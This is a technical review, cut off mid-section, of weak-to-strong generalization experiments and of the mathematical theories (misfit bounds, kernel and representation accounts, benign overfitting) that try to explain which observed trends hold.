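# Which Observed Weak-to-Strong Trends Current Theories Reproduce and Which They Miss

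## The experiment, the measure and the patterns to be explained

Weak-to-strong generalization is a machine learning phenomenon in which a capable model, trained on labels produced by a less capable model, often becomes more accurate than the model that produced them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), introduced the name and the standard experiment. The result seems odd because training pushes the capable model to reproduce the labels, including their mistakes, and a perfect fit would make it exactly as accurate as the less capable model. Since 2024, theorists have offered several mathematical explanations, which differ considerably in how much of the experimental evidence they cover.

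Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works while people can tell good outputs from bad ones, but it may fail for a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Nobody had such a model to test in 2023, so Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), calls this a simple analogy. The team gave two reasons why the results may look better than they would with humans supervising superhuman models. Future models may be much better at predicting human mistakes than current models are at predicting a small model's mistakes, and current models have already read many human-level answers during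 pretraining.

### Teacher, student and ceiling

Each run of the experiment needs a task with known answers and two pretrained models (networks that have so far learned only to predict text), one small and one large. The experimenters finetune the small model (train it further) on one half of the dataset, with true labels, to produce the teacher. They then run the teacher on the other half and keep its predictions as the weak labels.

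The student is the large model finetuned only on those weak labels. The strong ceiling is a fresh copy of the same large model finetuned on true labels, a reference for what the model could do with perfect supervision. The weak model, the student and the strong ceiling are all scored on the same test against the true answers.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, which share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest model took about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The paper's "GPT-2-level" teacher is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself.

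They ran the experiment in three settings:

- Twenty-two language datasets, covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and the like. The team turned every one into a yes-or-no task with balanced classes, so that guessing scores 50%. The weak labels are probabilities.
- Chess puzzles, where the model has to produce the best first move. The weak label is the single move that the teacher finds most likely.
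- The preference data behind ChatGPT. Here the model is a reward model: it gives each of two candidate replies a score, and the difference between the scores becomes a probability that a human rater prefers one of them.

Training differed between the settings, and some of the later arguments depend on these differences. The team trained language models for two passes over the data and stopped student training early according to accuracy on held-out weak labels. They trained chess models for five passes and reward models for one, both without early stopping.

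### Performance gap recovered

The standard measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and a student as good as the ceiling scores 1.

In a side experiment on images in the 2023 paper, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 56.6% accuracy. The student learned from AlexNet's labels, using features from a stronger network called DINO ResNet-50, and reached 60.7%. The same features with true labels gave 63.7%. The student therefore gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, a PGR of about 0.58.

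Burns and colleagues also tried a stronger student, built on a network called DINO ViT-B/8. It reached 64.2%, clearly better than the first student's 60.7%. But its ceiling was 74.9%, so it recovered only 7.6 of 18.3 points, a PGR of about 0.42, which is lower than the first student's. Anyone who claims that weak-to-strong generalization "improves with size" has to specify whether accuracy or PGR improves, because the two can move in opposite directions.

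PGR also becomes very sensitive when teacher and ceiling are close. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) proposes a modified training method and tests it on school mathematics problems, with Llama 3 8B teaching Llama 3 70B. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%, and PGR from 7% to 120%. These figures imply a gap of under six points between teacher and ceiling, so a gain of about six points in accuracy raised PGR by more than 100 points. PGR can therefore exceed 100%, and *EnsemW2S* (2025) reports another such value for a pair of GPT-2 models. The ratio is meaningless when the teacher beats the ceiling, so *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid in those cases.

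### The five patterns

The student outperformed its teacher in nearly every setting that Burns and colleagues tried. A theory that predicts only this result accounts for the effect's existence. The patterns below are harder to reproduce because a theory must also predict when the effect is large, when it is small and when it fades.

1. On language tasks PGR rises as the student gets larger, while on chess puzzles it falls.
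2. An auxiliary confidence loss, an added training term that pulls the student towards its own thresholded predictions even against the weak labels, helps a great deal on language tasks when the student is much larger than the teacher, and does slight harm when the student is small.
3. When the gap between the models is large, the student's true accuracy often climbs early in training and then drops, sometimes before it has seen any example twice.
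4. On the ChatGPT preference data, plain finetuning on weak labels recovers only a small part of the gap.
5. Recovery differs widely from task to task, even among language datasets that go through the same procedure.

This record begins with the 2023 paper, which remains the main source for some of the patterns. Outsiders cannot rerun its experiments exactly because the preference data are proprietary and the plots identify the language datasets only by number. However, OpenAI released code, and other groups have since repeated the basic experiment on open models.

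The research group EleutherAI ran one of the broader replications. The teacher, Qwen1.5 0.5B, had half a billion parameters, and the student, Llama 3 8B, had eight billion. The group used the 22 language datasets and a few others, 25 in all. It finetuned with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains small added matrices rather than every weight, and it used a validation set of weak labels to decide when to stop training the student early. On four datasets all three models were already near perfect, which left almost nothing to recover. On the other 21, PGR was above zero but varied strongly by dataset. The group's default training already included a confidence term, so its main result is not quite a replication of the plain method.

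EleutherAI's replication uses a single pair of models, so it can't show how recovery changes with student size. By EleutherAI's rule of thumb that pretraining compute grows with the square of the parameter count, the two models differ in compute by a factor of about 256, compared with ten million across the GPT-4 series. The replication does support the findings that the effect exists and that recovery varies between tasks.

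Other replications mostly add variety rather than extend the range tested. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the setup with newer open-weight models and again found that gains depend on the task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student on labels from a half-billion-parameter teacher, using three yes-or-no tasks that covered chat preferences, checking mathematics and checking code. They built the tasks to be hard to game, and most of their hand-tuned baseline methods reached a PGR of only about 0.2. This result tempers the more optimistic language results of 2023, but the models and the tasks both changed, so it doesn't isolate a cause.

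### What it takes to reproduce a trend

A theory of weak-to-strong generalization consists of assumptions about the models, the data and the training, and a conclusion about the student's error. Compatibility with an observed trend is an easy standard to meet, so this report uses four verdicts to distinguish the ways a theory can relate to a trend.

A theory *derives* a trend if the trend follows from its stated assumptions. It *allows* the trend if the opposite trend would fit the theory equally well, usually because the direction depends on a quantity the theory does not fix. It *is silent on* the trend if it has no term for what varies. It *conflicts with* the trend if its assumptions imply the opposite trend.

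For example, a theory might give the student's error as a function of how far the student's internal features line up with the teacher's mistakes. Making the student larger will change that alignment, but unless the theory also specifies the direction of the change, it allows PGR to either rise or fall. Adding the claim that larger models line up less with small models' mistakes would let the theory derive the rise, but that result would depend mostly on the added claim. A theory on which PGR always rises with student size would derive the language result but conflict with the chess result. To derive both, a theory needs something that distinguishes chess from the language tasks.

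A theory's assumptions also have to hold in the experiment it is meant to explain. Burns and colleagues remark that with unlimited training data, a model trained simply to fit the weak labels should learn to imitate them perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. No experiment contradicts this, because the actual runs make only a few passes over limited data. A theorem about the unlimited case can therefore be correct and still not explain the observed gains.

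All five patterns were published before the theories that might explain them. Someone who knows a result can choose assumptions that lead to it, often without meaning to, so deriving a known pattern is weaker evidence for a theory than correctly predicting a new one. Deriving several patterns at once from a few natural assumptions would still be impressive.

The 2023 paper lists estimating how well a student will generalize, without any true labels, as an open problem. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) derived a quantity for this purpose from their theory. It depends only on the two models' representations of a set of inputs, which are the feature vectors computed inside each network. They fixed the student, varied the teacher, and found strong rank correlations between the quantity and the student's error across 150 small teachers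 on molecular data, 22 teachers among models that turn text into vectors, and 28 language models teaching Qwen-7B.

This test comes closer to prediction than re-deriving the results of 2023 does, but it has limits. The quantity contains two adjustable settings. For the Qwen-7B experiment, the team also had to choose which activations to count as the representation, and they note that last-layer activations gave worse results than the ones they used. They varied the teacher and held the student fixed, so the test covers which teacher works best for a given student but not what happens as the student grows, which is the first of the five patterns.

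### Accuracy and squared error

The experiments and the theorems mostly use different measures of performance. Burns and colleagues report accuracy, the share of test examples the model gets right. EleutherAI reports ROC AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Most of the theorems concern squared error, the average squared difference between a predicted number and the true one, for a linear head on fixed features. In this simplified model, the pretrained network stays frozen and supplies a vector of features for each input, and training adjusts only the weights in a weighted sum of those features.

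Theorists like this setting because the trained solution has an explicit formula, and it is still the usual choice in 2026. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) begins with linear regression without a penalty on large weights. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) includes such a penalty and uses random features. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) prove in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that, under certain conditions, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's.

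*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) applies the PGR formula to high-dimensional linear regression. The formula still works with errors in place of accuracies, because the numerator and denominator both change sign, but the PGR value need not carry over.

A toy example from Xue and colleagues shows how much the two versions can differ. The quantity to predict, y, is a random number centred on zero. The teacher's input is y mixed with noise, while the student's features include y itself. For one setting of the noise, the teacher's squared error is 0.4. Training on the teacher's noisy predictions averages out the noise, and the student predicts 0.6 times y. This prediction has the right sign but is too small, so the student's squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. The ceiling's error is about zero, so PGR in squared error is (0.4 − 0.16)/0.4 = 0.6.

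If the task is instead to predict whether y is positive, the student is always right in the idealized limit of large samples, because 0.6 times y has the same sign as y. The ceiling is also always right, and the same formulas give the teacher an accuracy of about 78%. PGR in accuracy is therefore 1. Without any retraining, the student recovers 60% of the gap on one measure and all of it on the other. Its ROC AUC would also be 1, because ROC AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores.

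A student can also lower its squared error without gaining accuracy, for example by moving from 70% to 90% confidence on answers it already had right. So a theorem about squared error implies a trend in accuracy only with a further argument about where predictions fall relative to the decision threshold, and that argument is often missing.

The restriction to fixed features is a separate problem, since ordinary finetuning changes the whole network. The 2023 paper has two relevant results, which point to different conclusions. In one, Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment on a subset of the language tasks with linear probes, freezing every weight in both teacher and student and training only new linear classifiers on top. The trends looked qualitatively similar to those from full finetuning. The team found probes reliable enough for testing ideas, and got their first positive results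 with the confidence loss that way. This is decent support for using the simplified model to study the direction of a trend.

With true labels, linear probes on the student model's final-layer features averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks, against 82% for full finetuning. When the team finetuned the model on weak labels before fitting the probe with true labels, the probe's accuracy rose to 78%. Finetuning on flawed labels had changed the features so that a linear rule could more easily recover the correct answer. A theory with fixed features cannot represent that change, which could well be part of why students beat their teachers in practice.

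Xue and colleagues partly answer this objection by citing work suggesting that finetuning a large language model behaves much like training a linear model, with features built from the network's gradients (how its output responds to small changes in each weight) instead of its final activations. The 72% figure concerns only final activations, so it doesn't refute this. Their experiment with Qwen-7B is also some evidence that the theory can be useful where its assumptions don't hold. They finetuned the whole network with an ordinary classification loss and measured classification error, and the quantity they derived by assuming squared error and fixed features still tracked the results.

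Both bridges use evidence from language tasks. The 2023 paper has no probe comparison for chess or the preference data, the two settings where plain finetuning looked worst.

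## Misfit accounts of the gain

A student can beat its teacher only where the two disagree. The central claim of misfit accounts is that the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit, which is the average distance between their predictions on fresh data. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved this for squared error in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and later theorists have extended it to other losses.

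The claim is attractive because the theorem allows the teacher to be any function, and because misfit can be measured without true labels. If the claim held in practice, developers could use misfit to estimate how far a student had surpassed its teacher, even without those labels.

### The theorem and its proof

The setting is the previous section's model of a head trained on fixed features. Write y for the true answer to an input, w for the teacher's prediction, s for the student's, and E for the average over inputs. Charikar and colleagues assume that:

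- the functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set (all linear heads together form such a set);
- the true function is in the set, a condition that theorists call realizability;
- the student is the function in the set with the smallest average squared distance from the teacher, which in effect means unlimited weak labels and perfect training.

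Then

E(s − y)² ≤ E(w − y)² − E(s − w)²

or, in words, student error is at most teacher error minus misfit.

The proof treats every function as a point in space and the mean squared difference between two functions as a squared distance. Training on weak labels then amounts to finding the point in the set nearest to the teacher, which is the teacher's projection onto that set.

1. Write w − y as (w − s) + (s − y), square it and average. This gives teacher error = misfit + student error + 2c, where c = E[(w − s)(s − y)]. The identity holds for any three functions. Rearranged, it reads gain = misfit + 2c, so it remains to show that c is not negative.
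2. Move a small fraction t of the way from the student towards the truth, to the function s + t(y − s). Both ends are in the set and the set is convex, so this function is in the set too.
3. The student is the nearest point to the teacher, so the new function can't be nearer. Expanding the squares turns that statement into 2tc + t²E(y − s)² ≥ 0.
4. Divide by t and let t shrink to zero. What remains is c ≥ 0, and the theorem follows.

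The inequality becomes an equality exactly when c = 0. This happens whenever the student could have moved a little directly away from the truth without leaving the set, because the same argument then gives c ≤ 0. That move is always possible with unrestricted linear heads, the model most theorists study, so the gain equals the misfit in that model.

For example, suppose there are only two inputs. Each function is then a pair of predictions, which can be drawn as a point in the plane. The teacher predicts 3 on the first input and 2 on the second, so it is the point (3, 2). Errors below are summed over the two inputs; averaging would halve them.

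| Functions open to the student | Truth | Student after training | Teacher error | Misfit | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, then 0 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A number from 0 to 2, then 0 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 8 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Only (1, 0) or (5, 2) | (1, 0) | (5, 2) | 8 | 4 | 20 | −12 |
| Any number, then 0 | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | 4 | 4 | 8 | −4 |

In the top row, the student's set of functions is a whole line, and the gain equals the misfit. The student drops the teacher's mistake on the second input because it cannot reproduce it, but copies the mistake on the first input in full. Cutting the line to a segment makes the gain larger than the misfit. With only two isolated functions, the set is not convex, and the student selects the wrong one because it is nearer to the teacher. In the bottom row, the truth lies outside the set, and the student cannot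 reproduce the teacher's correct answer on the second input.

The toy example from Xue and colleagues in the previous section also satisfies the equality, because the misfit and the student's gain are both 0.24. The ceiling's error in that example is zero, so PGR in squared error equals misfit divided by teacher error.

### Limited data and a truth out of reach

Real students see finite samples, and real tasks rarely fit a frozen network perfectly. Charikar and colleagues therefore prove a looser version. Let ε be the error of the strong ceiling, n the number of weakly labelled examples and C a measure of how complex the set of heads is. If all outputs are bounded, then with probability at least 1 − δ the student's error is at most

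teacher error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼).

These extra terms weaken the bound substantially. Halving the sampling terms takes sixteen times as many examples because of the fourth root. The term in ε persists even with unlimited data. In the proof, it equals 2ε + 2√(ε × teacher error) + 2√(ε × prediction gap), where the prediction gap is the mean squared difference between the student and the strong ceiling. Suppose the teacher's error is 0.25 and the ceiling's error, ε, is 0.01. The first two pieces already add up to 0.12, so misfit would have to exceed about half of the teacher's error before the bound guaranteed any gain.

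For linear heads and unlimited data, the same geometry shows exactly how much misfit exceeds the gain. The difference is twice the average product of two residuals: the part of the teacher's prediction that the student can't fit, and the part of the truth that the ceiling can't fit. A decent teacher is probably right about some things that the student's frozen features can't capture, which makes this product positive. Misfit should therefore overstate the gain on real data.

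### Tests with squared error

Charikar and colleagues began with synthetic data. They used a random five-layer network to generate the true features, a two-layer network as the teacher and an eight-layer network as the student. They pretrained the teacher and student on ten tasks, froze both networks, and then ran 100 new tasks. For each new task, the teacher received 2,000 examples with true labels, and the student received 2,000 labelled by the teacher. Gain and misfit were nearly equal. They were also nearly equal when the team gave the student the true features, and when it made both the teacher and student by adding noise to the true network, with less noise for the student.

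With the true features and linear heads, the equality follows from the algebra, so the match mostly confirms that 2,000 examples were enough. The other two versions are better evidence because the true function lay outside the student's set, so the match could have failed. The match also held when the team applied a nonlinear function (tanh, ReLU or sigmoid) to the linear head's output, which makes the set non-convex.

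The most informative variant swapped the two roles, so that the better network taught the worse one. Misfit then matched how much worse the student did than its teacher. Pretraining on only five tasks with 250 examples each produced the same reversal without a swap, because it left the eight-layer student with worse features than its two-layer teacher. Misfit therefore doesn't show whether the student did better or worse than its teacher. It can be read as the gain only if one already knows that the student can represent the true function, which weakens the case for using it to estimate gains without true labels.

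The molecular tests used three datasets of properties such as solubility. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules for 100 passes over the data, and the teachers were eight two-layer networks of different widths, pretrained for two passes. Charikar and colleagues describe the gain as accurately characterized by misfit, but in all 24 combinations of teacher and dataset, the student's average error was higher than teacher error minus misfit, so the gain was smaller than the misfit. In five of the 24, teacher error minus misfit was negative, which is impossible for a squared error. They acknowledge that the extra terms must matter in those cases.

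Misfit also gives a rule for choosing among students trained by different teachers, which is to pick the student with the lowest value of teacher error minus misfit. On two datasets, the rule picked the best of the eight students. On the third, FreeSolv, it picked a student with an error of 5.00, when the best had 3.84. Choosing the student of the widest teacher would have given the same result on the first two datasets and a slightly better one on FreeSolv (4.78), though the FreeSolv figures are noisy. The misfit rule also requires some true labels to calculate the teacher's true error.

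For language, the team tested two tasks. A 110-million-parameter BERT student predicted scores on six rubrics for essays by English learners, and a 335-million-parameter student predicted ratings in French reviews of public services. Gain and misfit largely followed the same trend. However, these were regression tasks with frozen networks, while the 2023 experiments used yes-or-no tasks and full finetuning.

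### Beyond squared error

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalizes a model according to how little probability it gave to the right answer. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, carried the theorem over by replacing squared distance with a Bregman divergence. To build one, take a bowl-shaped function φ and draw its tangent at b. The divergence D(a, b) is the height of the curve above that tangent at a:

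D(a, b) = φ(a) − φ(b) − φ′(b)(a − b).

The Bregman divergence is the squared difference when φ(x) = x² and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence when φ is negative entropy. KL divergence differs from cross-entropy only by a term the student can't affect. Projections onto convex sets obey the same inequality for Bregman divergences as for squared distance, so the proof works almost unchanged. Mulgund and Pabbaraju keep the convexity and realizability assumptions and add a mild technical condition that KL satisfies.

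The theorem does not cover the training that Burns and colleagues ran. Its proof needs a student that minimizes the KL divergence from its own predictions to the teacher's. Ordinary finetuning minimizes the divergence in the other direction, which generally gives a different value.

Convexity is also harder to satisfy. The average of two logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve, so even a linear classifier on frozen features violates the assumption. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted mixture of k classifier heads. This adds an error term to the bound that shrinks like 1/√k, or √(c/k) with c classes, provided that regularization keeps the predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1.

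Using 100 heads, Mulgund and Pabbaraju found gain and misfit nearly equal on synthetic tasks with 2 to 100 classes, with more scatter at 100. They then used the smallest GPT-2 model to teach three larger ones on four public language datasets, and AlexNet to teach two stronger image networks. On all four language datasets, the student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger misfit went with lower student loss, but misfit consistently exceeded the gain. They attributed much of this gap to a failure of realizability, since even the strong ceiling had a substantial test loss. Gain and misfit matched much more closely when they scored teacher and student against the ceiling's predictions instead of the true labels, which supports their explanation. But the theorem then describes the student getting closer to what could be learned from true labels with the same frozen features, rather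 than closer to the truth.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a different KL version. Their models output one number between 0 and 1 for each input, and the team rescales these numbers to sum to one over all possible inputs. The result again requires convexity, realizability and training in the reversed direction; the usual direction needs a further assumption. On synthetic tasks modelled on those of Charikar and colleagues, the gain was again close to the misfit in both training directions. Because the rescaling is over inputs, the theorem is about regression rather than classification, where a model's probabilities sum to one over the possible answers to a single input.

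For actual classifiers, Yao and colleagues prove only that student error lies within C√misfit of teacher error, for some constant C. This bound limits the gain, because a student that barely disagrees with its teacher can't be much better. But the bound also permits an equally large loss, and they warn that excessive training can cause one.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) dropped both convexity and realizability in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. For squared error, their starting point amounts to the identity in step 1 of the proof, gain = misfit + 2c, which needs no assumptions. They then average over the randomness of training and bound how negative c can be, rather than showing that it is non-negative.

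A different draw of training data would have produced a different teacher. Take all the teachers that could have led to the student at hand, weight them by how likely they are given that student, and average their predictions. Xu and colleagues call the result the posterior mean teacher; write it as m. Their bound for squared error is

student error ≤ teacher error − misfit + 2√(student error) × √E(s − m)²,

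with every term averaged over teachers and students as well as inputs. If the student matches m exactly, the last term vanishes and the average gain equals the average misfit. Such a student has averaged away the accidents of one teacher's training, while keeping any mistake that all the teachers share.

This is the most general version, largely because it moves the difficulty into the last term. The student's own error, which the inequality is meant to bound, appears on both sides. Nobody can compute m directly in practice, and the guarantee holds on average over many possible teachers, so it may not hold for the one in use.

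Xu and colleagues work out one case in full, a very wide student with random features trained by ridge regression. If the teacher's weights have variance B and the student trains on γ < 1 examples per input dimension, misfit tends to B(1 − γ) and the last term tends to zero. With half as many examples as dimensions, the student removes half of the teacher's random error. The theory gives the size of the misfit in advance here, which is unusual, but the example is extreme. The average teacher's weights have a bounded total size spread over ever more dimensions, so the signal in the labels becomes negligible relative to the noise, and a model that always output zero would do better than the student.

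They also tested the idea with full finetuning of GPT-2 and Qwen models. On Amazon product reviews, students that learned from the combined predictions of several teachers had a lower test loss than students with one teacher, mainly because of lower variance, which fits the theory. But most of the students' loss came from bias, the systematic part of the error, so averaging out randomness addresses only the smaller part.

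### Why misfit doesn't settle the trends

If its assumptions hold, the misfit theorem implies that a student that disagrees with its teacher at all must outperform it. The theorem doesn't predict the size of the gain before training, because misfit, the student's disagreement with the teacher, can only be measured afterward. If the set of functions the student can learn includes the teacher's function, the trained student copies the teacher, and both misfit and gain are zero. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point this out, and Burns and colleagues expected the same outcome from unlimited data.

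The theorem mostly allows the five patterns without predicting them. When the truth is in the student's set and heads are linear, PGR in squared error is misfit divided by teacher error. The theorem does not determine whether that ratio rises or falls as the student grows, or explain why chess should differ from sentiment analysis. Measuring the ratio afterwards for each case records the pattern without explaining it.

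The inequality depends on the teacher's predictions but not its representation, so two teachers with the same error and the same misfit get the same guarantee, whatever features they used. Yet in the fixed-feature model, the teacher's features determine which mistakes it can make, and the student's features determine which of those mistakes it can copy. Predicting misfit before training would require comparing the two sets of features.

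## Kernel and representation accounts

Kernel and representation accounts hold that a student copies only the teacher errors that its own main features can express, and corrects the rest. Xue and colleagues give the most complete version. Their theorem expresses the prediction gap, which is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the strong ceiling, in terms of the teacher's and student's features. In principle, one can therefore work out before training the student which of the teacher's mistakes it will copy.

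### The prediction-gap theorem

This setting again uses linear heads on frozen features, but adds a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. The student trains on n examples labelled by the teacher.

Xue and colleagues split each model's features into two parts. The principal representation consists of the directions in which the features vary, and correlate with the labels, in nearly the same way in a finetuning sample as in the whole population. The remainder must either be very small or look like random noise, meaning that every example's remainder has about the same length and is nearly at right angles to every other's. Because these noisy remainders barely overlap, a model can use them to memorize individual training examples, but what it memorizes has almost no effect on new inputs.

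This fairly broad assumption covers features with few effective dimensions relative to the sample size. It also covers features with a few strong directions and a huge number of weak random ones, which is closer to how theorists picture very large networks.

The next ingredient is the kernel, an n-by-n table of inner products between the representations of every pair of examples. Write K for the student's kernel, computed from its principal representation only, β for its ridge penalty and γ for the size of its noise-like remainder, which acts as an additional penalty. Then

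P_s = (K/n) × (K/n + (β + γ)I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. P_w is the same expression for the teacher, computed on the same n inputs.

These matrices filter patterns in the labels. Each eigenvector of K/n is a pattern of labels across the n examples, and its eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the features represent that pattern. P_s multiplies the pattern by λ/(λ + β + γ). If β + γ is 0.1, a pattern with eigenvalue 0.9 keeps 90% of its size, and one with eigenvalue 0.01 keeps about 9%. P_s removes patterns that the features don't represent at all. With no penalty and no remainder, P_s would be an exact projection onto what the student's main features can express, so Xue and colleagues call it a scaled projection.

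Let y be the list of true labels on the student's n examples. The student never sees these labels; they appear only in the analysis. The theorem states that, with high probability,

prediction gap = ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖²/n, up to terms that vanish as the samples grow.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- P_w y is the part of the true labels that the teacher's main features can express, so (I − P_w)y is what the teacher gets wrong.
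- Multiplying by P_s keeps the part of that error that the student's main features can express.
- Squaring the length and dividing by n gives the average squared size of what is left.

The prediction gap measures the student's distance from the ceiling rather than from the truth. If the ceiling is nearly perfect, the prediction gap is approximately the student's error. With small penalties and well-behaved features, the student's error is approximately the prediction gap plus the ceiling's error. In general, the square root of the student's error is at most the sum of the square roots of the prediction gap and the ceiling's error.

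The theorem is also consistent with the misfit result of Charikar and colleagues. If the ceiling is perfect and P_s is an exact projection, the teacher's error splits into the part the student can express, which becomes the student's error, and the part it can't, which becomes the misfit. This is their equality, with a formula for the size of each part.

This split also implies that the student gains when the teacher's features mix the right answer with something irrelevant that the student's main features don't capture. Suppose a teacher's best feature for judging whether a film review is positive also responds to the review's length. Some of the teacher's errors will then depend on length, and a student whose main features track sentiment but not length can't reproduce them. If the teacher instead leaves out a pattern that the student could have learned, the student won't supply it, because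 the weak labels contain no trace of it.

### Copied errors and benign overfitting

The toy example from earlier sections shows how this works for any level of noise. The true answer y has variance 1, and the student's one useful feature is y itself. The teacher's one useful feature is √η·y + √(1 − η)·ζ, where ζ is independent noise with variance 1 and η, between 0 and 1, is the signal strength. Both models also have very many random noise features.

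1. The teacher trains on true labels. The best it can do is multiply its useful feature by √η, so it predicts ηy + √(η(1 − η))·ζ.
2. The teacher's prediction differs from the truth in two ways. It shrinks y by a factor of η, which contributes (1 − η)² to the squared error, and it adds noise, which contributes η(1 − η). The total is 1 − η.
3. The student's main feature can express multiples of y but not ζ. On fresh data, it predicts ηy, and its error is (1 − η)².
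4. The student's gain is therefore η(1 − η). On fresh data the two models differ only by the noise term, so the misfit is also η(1 − η).
5. The ceiling's error is approximately zero, so PGR in squared error is η(1 − η)/(1 − η), which is simply η.

| Signal strength η | Teacher error | Student error | Gain = misfit on fresh data | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
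| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The student copies all of the shrinkage and none of the noise. A better teacher always raises PGR here, but the absolute gain peaks at η = 0.5 because a good teacher leaves the student little error to correct.

The student also fits its training labels almost perfectly, including the noise. It has far more noise features than training examples, so it can use each example's signature to memorize the value of ζ in that example's label. A new input has a different signature, so the memorized values barely affect the prediction. At η = 0.6, the distance between student and teacher is therefore close to zero on the training examples and 0.24 on new ones. Anyone who measured misfit on the training set would wrongly conclude that the student had gained nothing.

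Statisticians call this benign overfitting, in which a model fits the errors in its training labels and still generalizes well. Xue and colleagues prove that it occurs in weak-to-strong training under three conditions. The ceiling must be nearly perfect, the student's remainder must be noise-like enough to fit any labels, and the prediction-gap formula must give a value lower than the teacher's error by a fixed amount. Overfitting then does harm only where the teacher's errors fall within the student's main features.

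Wu and Sahai (2025) had already studied the effect in classification in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, using a specific model of the data in which the student's features suit the task better than the teacher's. Xue and colleagues credit them with examining how the result depends on the number of weak labels, and Oliveira and Paquette describe the result as a transition from random guessing to perfect generalization.

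Benign overfitting matters because large networks can memorize arbitrary labels. The prediction-gap theorem covers students that fit every weak label and still improve, as well as students that improve by failing to fit some of them. A theory that attributes improvement only to failing to fit the weak labels would not cover the first group.

### Accidental errors in the teacher

In the toy example, the teacher's features are inadequate, and more training data would not help it. But students also outperform teachers on easier tasks, where the teacher's features are probably good enough. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains this case. Its teacher makes mistakes because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels, so some of its errors depend on which labeled examples it happened to get.

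They assume that:

- each model's relevant features occupy a subspace with few dimensions, d_w for the teacher and d_s for the student (the intrinsic dimensions);
- both sets of features can represent the true function well, so that the remaining approximation errors are small compared with the noise in the true labels;
- both models have enough data to determine their heads, with n true labels for the teacher and N weak labels for the student.

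They also define a correlation dimension, written here as c, which measures how much the two subspaces overlap. It is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between them. It is zero if the subspaces are at right angles and equals the smaller of d_w and d_s if one contains the other.

The teacher's error from noise is proportional to d_w/n. The student's is proportional to

c/n + (d_s/N) × (d_w − c)/n.

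The first term is noise in the shared directions, which the student copies in full. The second is noise in directions that only the teacher uses. These errors are unrelated to the student's features, so they act like independent label noise, which the student averages out, scaling this term by d_s/N.

Suppose the teacher uses 100 dimensions and learns from 1,000 true labels, which gives it an error of 0.1 in units of the noise variance. The student uses 20 dimensions, shares 10 of them with the teacher, and learns from 2,000 weak labels. Its error is 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.09, or about 0.011, roughly a ninth of the teacher's. If the student's features included all of the teacher's, c would be 100 and the student's error would be 0.1, the same as the teacher's.

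Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the task of identifying a car's brand from a photograph. The teacher relies on the car's complicated design, and the student relies on its simple logo. Either is enough to identify the brand. The teacher's accidental mistakes depend on details of design that have almost nothing to do with logos, so the student can't learn them systematically.

On this account, a student needs some of the directions in its teacher's representation to lie outside its own, but it doesn't have to know more than the teacher. It also helps if the student represents the task in fewer dimensions, and Dong and colleagues cite earlier measurements suggesting that better-pretrained language models tend to do so. Besides their own experiments on synthetic, image and language tasks, they cite some evidence that this difference in directions matters. *Great Models Think Alike and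 this Undermines AI Oversight* found a strong negative correlation between weak-to-strong performance and how similar the two models are.

The two accounts mostly complement each other. Dong and colleagues leave out errors that come from inadequate features, while Xue and colleagues study samples large enough that chance errors in the main features mostly average out. A real teacher probably makes both kinds of error. In both accounts, the student avoids the errors that its own main features can't express.

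### Wider networks with random features

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) question whether the student in several earlier theories is really stronger than its teacher. If it improves because it can't represent the teacher's function, it may just have different biases. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* therefore studies a student that is clearly stronger because it is much wider than its teacher, and infinitely wide in most of the analysis. Both models are two-layer networks whose first layer stays at its random initial values, so training changes only the output weights.

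The teacher trains on unlimited true labels, so its only source of error is its limited width. The student trains on unlimited labels from the teacher, using gradient descent with very small steps. It can express the teacher's function and would eventually reproduce it, so training has to stop early.

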